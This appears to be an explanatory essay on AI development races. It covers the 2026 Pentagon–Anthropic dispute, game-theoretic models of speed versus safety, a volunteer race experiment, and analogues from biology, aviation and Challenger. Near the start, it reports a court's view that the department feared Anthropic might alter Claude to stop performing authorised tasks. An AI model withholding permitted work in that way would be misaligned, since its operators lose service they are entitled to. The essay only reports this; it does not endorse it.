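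Anthropic's model Claude had supported military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

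Trump and Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August, sets out these measures, calls the record behind them "slim", and finds that the Pentagon illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI.

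A month later, in a separate case under a different law, an appeals court in Washington ruled by two votes to one that the department could keep Claude out of its systems. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

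The department's best argument is that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Attorney General Todd Blanche said in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that commanders can't make plans that depend on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful missions. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights, but it could have acted on that claim by choosing another supplier, without punishing Anthropic's unrelated business.

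Two of the judges also relied on the unpredictability of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". But every large language model is hard to predict, including the ones that would replace Claude. If unpredictability justifies excluding a supplier, it also justifies testing every supplier's models thoroughly, but the January strategy treats testing as an obstacle.

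### Can an unreliable system weaken an army?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had already argued against trading reliability for speed. They point out that American engineers set strict limits on nuclear risk during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people. No comparable limit exists for military AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies are filling the gap with weaker standards of their own. They warn that adversaries could exploit the resulting flaws, so a rushed American force might be weaker against China.

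Their argument rests on engineering principles rather than a comparison of armies, but real accidents support it. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people on the American and British side. Operators routinely relied on the automatic settings. The department could reply that soldiers may also die if slow adoption leaves them without a tool that would have found the enemy sooner. Which danger is greater depends on the error rates of particular systems, which testing measures.

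### The nine-country experiment

Human supervision is the usual safeguard against such errors, but it fails if people trust the machine too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answers, and did so 23% of the time.

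The results depended on how much people knew about AI and had used it. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background switched 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People seem to be most easily swayed when they know enough to feel comfortable with AI but not enough to recognise its mistakes.

After adjusting for other factors, people were only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch when the AI was described as well tested. If soldiers behave the same way, they won't make up for skipped tests by being more sceptical.

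The switching rate includes people who correctly took good advice, so it is an imperfect measure of over-reliance. The participants were also civilians with nothing at stake. Still, the pattern suggests a risk for any army that gives AI to millions of people at once, since a short course could move many of them from wariness to overconfidence. NSPM-11 requires an AI curriculum for national security staff, and how thoroughly it teaches them may matter more than how many of them take it.

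The experiment can't show whether people in authoritarian states defer to machines more. Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for differences between countries instead of reporting each country's result, and their Chinese and Russian samples included only city dwellers.

### How much regime type explains

Factors other than regime type explain more of the known pattern. South Korea developed a semi-autonomous gun to guard its border with the North, and Israel has invested in AI to predict rocket launches. Both are democracies that face serious threats and have plenty of money but few potential recruits. Since 2022, Ukraine and Russia have rushed cheap drones into service, with growing use of automatic guidance, although only Ukraine is a democracy. War and a shortage of soldiers seem to lead democratic and authoritarian governments alike to automate their armed forces.

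Democracies also press their armed forces from above to adopt AI. Hegseth's staff must rank AI projects by speed and impact, and funding will depend on measures of how much people use each system. An American officer can raise a usage figure without improving a unit, much as Chinese city officials can count connected cameras without showing that they are useful. The two governments also don't differ clearly in their statements about keeping humans in control of military AI.

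Regime type matters more for what happens when someone objects than for how fast armed forces adopt AI. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, sue and win one of its cases, and a senator could demand answers about testing. Such challenges don't guarantee that American systems are reliable, and Anthropic still lost its military business, but they make bad decisions harder to hide. A Chinese officer who finds that a new planning system fails in exercises has to report it to superiors who have just watched colleagues disappear in a purge, and outsiders cannot know how often such reports reach the top.

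## Why would rivalry make a careful developer take more risk?

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of the choice between speed and caution that Hegseth faced. The developers in these models want to avoid a disaster and calculate the odds correctly, but they take risks because a rival might finish first. Without competitors, they would usually take far more care.

### Two careful teams

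*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, representing its talent, money and ideas, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster leaves every team with nothing.

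A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, its payoff is 1 minus enmity, which measures how much worse a rival's win is for the team than its own. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it regards the rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. If full precautions took ten months, this would be a lead of three months. The leader could choose a safety level of 0.3 and still tie with a rival that took no precautions. The leader would like total safety, but then the follower could win by choosing a safety level of 0.6. So the leader looks for the highest safety level at which the follower has no reason to overtake.

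Let s be the leader's safety level. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety level to just under s − 0.3, which would also be its payoff. If it stays behind, its payoff is (1 − enmity) × s. Overtaking is better only if

s − 0.3 > (1 − enmity) × s, which simplifies to s > 0.3 ÷ enmity.

The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

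With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. The follower gets nothing by staying behind, so it would accept any odds. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower could still win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.3, but a 30% chance of the whole prize is worth no more to it than a 60% chance of a result half as good. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win with an expected payoff of almost 0.5, which beats the 0.4 it would get by staying behind.

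In the model, two teams that are exactly level take no precautions, and disaster is certain. Both would do better to toss a coin and let the winner proceed alone with full precautions, but they have no way to make that promise binding.

### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum. A high maximum means that talent matters more than cutting corners. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give:

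| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, maximum 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands has to plan for the average race, in which a small cut in safety only slightly improves its chance of winning. Once it learns that its rival is close, it knows that a small cut could decide the race. Other teams will learn that they have a comfortable lead, but in the first two rows this can't reduce the danger, because teams without that information were already taking full precautions.

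The last row shows an exception. When capabilities differ little and enmity is low, a race is safer if every team knows everything than if each team knows only its own capability. More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

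In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022; later version published as *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, 2023), Emery, Park and Trager traced the harmful effect of knowing rivals' capabilities to the assumption that even the slightest advantage guarantees victory. In their model, the outcome depends partly on luck, so a team that is slightly ahead can still lose. Cutting corners then improves a team's chances less, and teams that learn they are far apart compete less fiercely. The race is often safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. This knowledge makes the race more dangerous only when small advantages are close to decisive.

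The AI market has so far looked more like the race with luck, since an AI system that is some months behind can still win customers. A race to superintelligence might be much closer to the original model if a few months' lead brought a decisive strategic advantage.

Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous when the loser's AI can too, because losers tend to be weaker teams that have taken fewer precautions, and each team relies on the others' precautions instead of taking its own.

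### Whether a bigger lead helps

In the two-team model, a bigger lead always makes the leader more careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied states that can wait and learn how to make a technology safer before they use it. In their model, if the rivalry is moderate or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Emery and colleagues report that in an earlier version of this model, a wider gap lowered the risk of disaster when enmity was low but raised it when enmity was high.

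On this reasoning, if American export controls widen the gap with China, they make a mild rivalry safer and a bitter one more dangerous. Whether they raise or lower the risk therefore depends on how badly each government thinks it would suffer if the other won, which is hard to know from outside.

Sharing knowledge has a similar problem. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) found that a leader can sometimes prevent a race by sharing other discoveries with a follower that gives up the dangerous technology. But if knowledge shared to improve safety also helps the follower build more capable AI, it shrinks the lead. In the two-team model with an enmity of 1, cutting the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster from 70% to 90%, unless the shared knowledge also made precautions easier to take.

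### When caution survives without regulation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers that copy strategies that seem to work for others. Any two of them race over many rounds. Both earn something from their products in every round, and the first to finish the last round wins a much larger prize. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and others take them in the first round and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. A developer that skips precautions moves faster but risks losing everything it has earned.

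Suppose the prize is close and far larger than ordinary earnings, and skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones also share it but get it sooner, which makes it worth 1.5 times as much in the model. A 33% chance of disaster cancels out that gain, so the two are better off both being safe only if the chance is higher than that.

But safe behaviour will spread only if it does better than unsafe behaviour against a mixture of rivals. If half the rivals are safe, a safe developer shares the prize with them and loses to the rest, so it gets a quarter of the prize on average. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from safe rivals and shares it with unsafe ones, so it averages three quarters, and it also finishes 1.5 times as fast. The safe developer does better only if the chance of disaster is above 78%.

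When the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, developers drift towards taking no precautions, even though they would all gain if they were all careful. Han and colleagues think regulation is needed in this range. In a short race, the problem remains even if developers copy their rivals' last move. Above 78%, fear of disaster is enough to keep most developers careful. Below 33%, the researchers warn, safety rules would do harm by delaying the benefits.

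That warning shouldn't be applied to catastrophes. The model measures welfare by the developers' average payoff. Its thresholds stay the same even if one developer's disaster also hurts the others, but it leaves out harm to people outside the race. A 30% chance of failure might be reasonable for a start-up with an unproven product, but it would be unacceptable if failure killed bystanders.

When the prize is very distant, developers depend mainly on what they earn along the way, and careful behaviour is much more common. They may even be more cautious than is good for them. So a developer's behaviour depends on how soon it expects the prize as well as how dangerous it thinks AI is. If Chan is right about what China's leaders want from AI, those leaders have less reason to skip tests than an American company that expects superintelligence within a few years.

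In these simulations, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, reran the race on networks in which a few developers have many rivals and most have only a few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common. They suggest a regulator could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected companies.

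### The prize and the shared risk

A racing lab may go too fast because it wants to beat its rivals, or because it ignores some of the harm its speed could do to them. Gan (2026) tries to separate these reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

One reason is that moving faster improves a lab's chance of winning commercial leadership. That benefits the lab but not the industry as a whole, because some lab will win however fast they all move. The other reason is what Gan calls the hazard externality. If there are three similar labs, a catastrophe destroys the value of all three, but when each lab decides how fast to move, it counts only its own loss and ignores the other labs' losses, roughly two thirds of the total.

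The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for making AI more capable, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. Knowledge about safety builds up over time, so a lab that advances more slowly is better prepared when it reaches each dangerous stage.

Gan then works out how much a month of delay must reduce the risk before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule that binds every lab, the delay must cut cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risks, by 0.25 percentage points to make up for the longer wait for the money. A racing lab requires a further 0.5 points because it counts only a third of the risk, and another 7.5 points because it could lose the prize by waiting. The total is about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

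| Three labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the risk it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

(The 37 months comes from putting the 3.1% into Gan's formula for arrival dates.) If the common rule also required labs to spend 25% of their compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. Without a limit on speed, the same safety requirement would lead labs to raise their research share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6%.

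The two reasons for haste reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the risk gives every advantage of speed three times as much weight relative to the danger. This makes it impossible to say exactly how much of the problem is due to the reward for speed. Removing that reward first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after labs already count the full risk closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%, or 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

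None of these numbers is a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. He also chose the strength of the competition for the prize so that labs in the model would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore shows how much labs would have to care about being first for such a fast race to make sense to them, but it can't show that they do care that much.

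The 69 months are also less realistic than they look. Labs in that scenario spend almost nothing on capability research and rely on the growth of compute, which doubles every six months and so grows about 2,900-fold over the period. If the common rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. Delay is useful only if safety research progresses in the meantime. When Gan assumes that labs learn nothing about safety, even the common rule doesn't slow them down, because waiting longer only adds months of exposure to danger.

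A single careful lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cut its research share to 0.06%, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Perfect openness would work as well as the common rule, because if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would feel the full effect of the risk it added. But real labs publish late and keep some work private, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the discoveries too.

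### Racing for something that isn't worth winning

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) use a different model and reach a similar conclusion about competition. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and the danger rises.

Once enough companies are racing, they all keep going even though AGI has become a bad bet for every one of them. Dropping out wouldn't protect a company from a disaster that another company caused, so, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Their calls for regulation may be both sincere and self-interested, since a rule that binds every company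 would relieve the pressure on each of them.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make the race safer when there are few companies, because they put some of the extra resources into safety. Limits on compute could therefore make the race more dangerous when there are few companies and safer when there are many.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about a single careful company. They expect its rivals to slow down too if it can convince them that it will go slowly. In Gan's model, if one company slows down a little, its rivals do the same when the prize is large compared with the value that every surviving company keeps, but speed up when the prize is comparatively small.

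Governments may be in the same position. Investors usually wait when a project is extremely uncertain, but the United States and China are speeding up even though they acknowledge that AGI could be catastrophic. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models this as a preemption game, in which each side moves early because it fears the other will move first.

### When two rivals can both hold back

The labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed whenever they like. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises steadily. There is no danger until the more advanced firm passes the threshold. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

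In one example, the threshold rises at half the firms' maximum speed. A firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. If both firms slow down to match the threshold, each loses 1 in profit growth from its own progress but regains 0.5 because its rival is slower too. The net loss is 0.5, compared with 1 for a firm that slows down alone.

The outcome depends on how these costs compare with the rate of disaster while racing, adjusted for how that rate grows as the firms pull further ahead of the threshold:

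- Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown, because each earns more by racing.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and holding back are both stable. Each firm does whatever it expects the other to do.
- Above 1, endless racing is no longer stable. A firm that starts level with the threshold gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, firms may race only because they don't trust each other to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a rate of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, then resumes the race, ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. So it races, although both firms would prefer to hold back together. Faster progress on safety and greater patience make holding back easier to sustain.

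Secrecy makes an agreement to slow down harder to sustain. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when a model is released, six months after the rival builds it. A firm that breaks the agreement can then work at full speed for six months before anyone notices, and gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. In the middle range, the agreement fails if firms can hide their progress for too long. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in placing outside evaluators such as METR, a group that tests frontier models, inside the labs.

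Competitors use information differently in the two models, which explains why this result seems to contradict the finding that more information makes races more dangerous. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to judge how tempting it is to cut corners. Firms that can respond to each other can use it to catch cheating, and the fear of being caught deters them from cheating. Regular checks on what labs are doing are therefore easier to defend than a single announcement of who is ahead.

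### What if there is more than one winner?

Most of these models share some strong assumptions, and relaxing one usually reduces the danger. The original model, for example, assumes that the race has a single winner. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) let the competitors promise in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then hurts less, which has the same effect as lower enmity.

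Suppose the developers all pledge half of the prize to good causes, which they value as highly as their own profits. An enmity of 1 then acts like an enmity of 0.5, so a leader with a lead of 0.3 doubles its safety level from 0.3 to 0.6. If they value the donations somewhat less, the safety level rises less, to 0.48 with what the paper calls a donation enmity of 0.4. A market in which several companies can make good profits should have a similar effect without any pledge. The pledge would be hard to enforce, because a company that had just built the most powerful technology in the world might be able to ignore its promises.

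### What if safety doesn't cost speed?

In the two-team model, every precaution slows the developer down. If researchers halved this safety tax, a team with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 would raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.6. If precautions didn't slow developers at all, even teams that were tied would take all of them.

Developers may use part of any gain in safety research to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would have cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs had kept to the same speed. But they put more of their compute into capability research, and the chance fell only to 66%.

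Safety can also help a product sell. In the model that Cimpeanu and colleagues use, customers reject a product if they find out that its developer skipped precautions. Two developers compete in each round for sales worth 4, precautions cost 1, and skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If customers never find out, a developer with an unsafe rival earns 0.6 by being safe and 2 by being unsafe. If customers find out half the time, the same developer earns 1.8 by being safe and 1.5 by being unsafe, even before counting the risk of disaster.

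This is how competition is supposed to work in ordinary markets, and it may well work for AI products whose faults customers can see. But it depends on sales mattering to developers. In the paper's short race, the final prize is worth 10,000 over 100 rounds, or 100 a round, and no developer will give up much of that for sales worth 4. Customers are also unlikely to punish a danger that stays hidden until a model is much more capable.

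### What if the disaster isn't shared?

In the two-team model, the follower has little to lose by taking risks, because a disaster caused by the leader would ruin it too. If a disaster instead hurt only the team that caused it, and left the other team as well off as if its rival had succeeded, a follower with an enmity of 0.5 would be sure of a payoff of 0.5 by staying behind. A leader with a lead of 0.3 could therefore raise its safety level from 0.6 to 0.8 without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

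The change makes no difference at an enmity of 1, because the follower still gets nothing when it loses. Making developers pay for the damage they cause would therefore slow a race between companies that can accept second place more than a race between governments that see losing as ruinous.

The harm from many AI failures falls mainly on the developer, as when customers abandon a product that keeps making mistakes. But losing control of a very capable system would also harm others, and most of the victims would have had no part in the race. Even Gan's common rule leaves them out, because it maximises the joint payoff of the labs. Fudenberg and Koh also leave them out by counting only lost profits, but they note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took the wider losses into account.

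## How do people behave in races, in experiments and in other industries?

The developers in these models work out the odds and act on them, but real people misjudge risks and copy one another, so the models are worth checking against real behaviour. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid pairs of volunteers to play a simple version of the race that Han and colleagues had modelled.

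### A race for £2

Each volunteer ran a company and faced one anonymous rival. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe development earned 1 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the company that had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. If the two were level, they split the prize.

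Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback for having been unsafe. Their chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a player who was unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race but did not harm the rival.

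The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions, 58% of them unsafe. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's taste for gambling would predict how often they played unsafe. Both predictions failed. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time at either level of risk, and their earlier choices among six gambles did not usefully predict how they would play.

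The rules help explain why the higher risk made so little difference. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who are always safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them plays unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with a 10% risk of losing it, for an expected 99 points. This gave everyone a strong reason to play unsafe occasionally, but many people did so often. A winner who had been unsafe in five of the nine rounds would have had a 50% chance of losing everything.

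The researchers later added the 10% version, in which people played unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than in the other two versions. But the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, and the volunteers took part at different times. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and taste for gambling, the researchers found no significant difference.

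### Copying a rival

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Such findings deserve less confidence, because researchers who try many comparisons will find some patterns by chance.

The clearest pattern was that people tended to do what their rival had just done. Among players who had been safe in the previous round, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.83 times as high if their rival had played unsafe than if the rival had played safe (a regression coefficient of 0.607). That would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to 65%. The effect was weaker in the type of model that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. In that model, the odds were only 1.33 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

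The paper's title refers to a shakier finding. After rounds in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of unsafe play, so players who were behind took more risks. But this result is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant if the model leaves out players' first moves. After rounds in which players had been unsafe themselves, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe again. The evidence that people copy their rivals is much stronger than the evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

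### From paired volunteers to governments

Everyone in the experiment played against a rival, so it can't show that competition made anyone less careful. Some people might have chosen the faster option for the extra points even without a rival. The players also couldn't talk to each other but saw every move their rival made, whereas governments can negotiate but often can't see what the other side is doing. A government also has advisers, months to decide and far more than £2 at stake, and a disaster it caused could kill people in both countries.

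The volunteers' behavior offers some support for Fudenberg and Koh's idea that rivals may race or hold back depending on what they expect of each other. If officials copy their rivals as these players seem to have done, one reckless move could lead both sides to take more and more risks. The same habit could sustain restraint, provided each side can see that the other is being careful.

Role-playing games put people in situations closer to those that officials face. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which two teams usually play governments and two play technology companies. Each team decides which AI research to fund and which policies to pursue, and can keep some decisions secret. Players often reached international agreements but found it hard to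 keep them robust. In most sessions, the companies advanced faster than the governments could respond.

These results are weak evidence about real crises. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The three facilitators who decided what happened after each move had also helped design the game, and they later wrote up its lessons. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players already worked on AI or were training to, and those at the conference sessions belonged to a community that worries a great deal about AI risk. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Cambridge research centre where the game began, one purpose of the game is to make those risks "feel more plausible". It may do that well, and may show officials problems they hadn't considered, without indicating how often those problems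 will occur.

### Biologists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Scientists deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which gives each structure objective scores for technical quality. This makes the field an unusually good place to measure whether racing leads to worse work.

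Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind. Because they couldn't observe how much competition each team expected, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each result, using facts known before the project began, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. Projects with more predicted citations should attract more rivals, and they did. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to involve a race than those at the 10th. Their teams finished more than two months sooner, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

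Important proteins may be harder to work on, but that would explain only part of the gap in quality. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded consortia, whose job is to map as many proteins as possible and which publish papers on only about a fifth of them. As the potential of the project rose, the consortia's quality fell less steeply than other researchers' did, whereas the two would have fallen equally if difficulty explained the whole gap. Hill and Stein attribute the remaining loss, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. If the scores follow a bell curve, a loss of that size would move a structure from the middle of the ranking to roughly the 35th percentile.

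One awkward result is that structures for which the database shows two teams raced were no worse than the rest. Hill and Stein reply that scientists hurry because they fear a rival, whether or not one exists, so recorded races are a poor measure of the pressure they feel. That is reasonable, but it means the estimate depends heavily on using a project's potential as a proxy for competition.

A survey experiment avoids this difficulty because Hill and Stein could vary the competition themselves. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. The biologists expected to finish in 11 months when told that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and in 17 months when told that a rival was unlikely. They also planned fewer checks when a rival was likely, but an index of six kinds of check fell by only 3.4%, so some of the time saved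 might have come from working harder rather than from being careless. Most of the other fields surveyed showed the same pattern, though people may not act as they say they would in an imaginary case.

The damage was mostly repairable. Later teams usually produced a better version, but this cost more than it would have cost the first team to slow down. Hill and Stein put the total cost of the later work at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

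The scientists also seem to have overestimated how much they would lose by coming second. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams who lost a race received 21% fewer citations. Scientists had expected to lose 59%, according to a summary of the research quoted by iSchools, an association of university departments. In terms of the two-team model, they acted as if enmity were higher than it was.

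### Why airlines mostly stayed careful

Airlines and aircraft makers also compete hard, but Will Hunt's 2020 study of the industry for the University of California, Berkeley, found that competition had not eroded safety standards as AI arrived. Companies were slow to use AI in the systems that keep a plane in the air.

This caution took decades to develop. About 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began, according to Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, but the risk of dying on an American airline has been almost zero over the past five years.

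Aviation differs from the race to publish protein structures in several ways. A crash is impossible to hide, and investigators publish its causes. Anyone can look up a protein structure's quality scores too, but researchers who publish a poor one suffer little and still get the credit for being first. An aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator before its plane carries passengers, and its competitors have to pass the same tests, so it gains less by rushing. It can also expect lawsuits from the victims' families after a crash. A crash can scare people away from flying with any airline, which gives competitors a reason to share what they know about safety. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributes, and they tend to reinforce each other. Lawsuits, for example, are much easier to win once investigators have found the cause.

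Safety protections don't always work. In the early 2010s Boeing hurried to update its 737 after Airbus launched a more efficient rival, the A320neo. Boeing withheld information from regulators about a flaw in the new plane's flight-control software, and two crashes then killed 346 people, as Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) recounts. A congressional investigation concluded that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. The American regulator had also let Boeing's own employees do part of the safety approval. Public anger, lawsuits and a worldwide grounding came only after the crashes. Only the regulator could have stepped in before them, and it didn't know enough to use its power.

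### The first atomic test and the Challenger launch

During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites this as an example of the project accepting more risk than it might otherwise have. Several of the project's scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made it less cautious.

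The calculation makes this a poor example of recklessness, since the physicists checked the danger before accepting it. But they were still hurrying after the original reason for the race had gone. Germany had surrendered two months before they tested the bomb on 16 July 1945. Their deadline by then was the Potsdam conference, which opened the next day and where President Truman was to meet Stalin.

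After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, the presidential commission investigating the disaster described "relentless pressure" on NASA to fly more often. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and wanted to reach 24 a year. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that the cold might stop the rockets' rubber seals from working and advised against launching below 12°C. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The commission also found that seals had been damaged on earlier flights, and that managers had come to accept this because those shuttles had returned safely.

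The pressure on the shuttle program came from NASA's own promises to its customers and to Congress, not from a rival about to overtake it. An agreement between two competing governments might therefore leave much of the haste, because managers would still have budgets to defend and launch dates to meet.

### When speed displaced care

Whether these people cut corners depended less on having a rival than on whether a hasty job could still win. The shuttle program cut corners without a close rival. The biologists got credit for a poor structure, and the volunteers could take the whole prize with a single unsafe move. Airlines have plenty of rivals, but one that crashes loses customers as well as the plane.

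People aren't always careful, even when they would suffer the consequences of failure themselves. The volunteers could lose all their winnings, but they played unsafe more than half the time because the prize was large and they might avoid a failure. NASA's earlier flights had survived damage to their seals. A run of successes can make a danger look smaller than it is, especially if the worst failures are rare.

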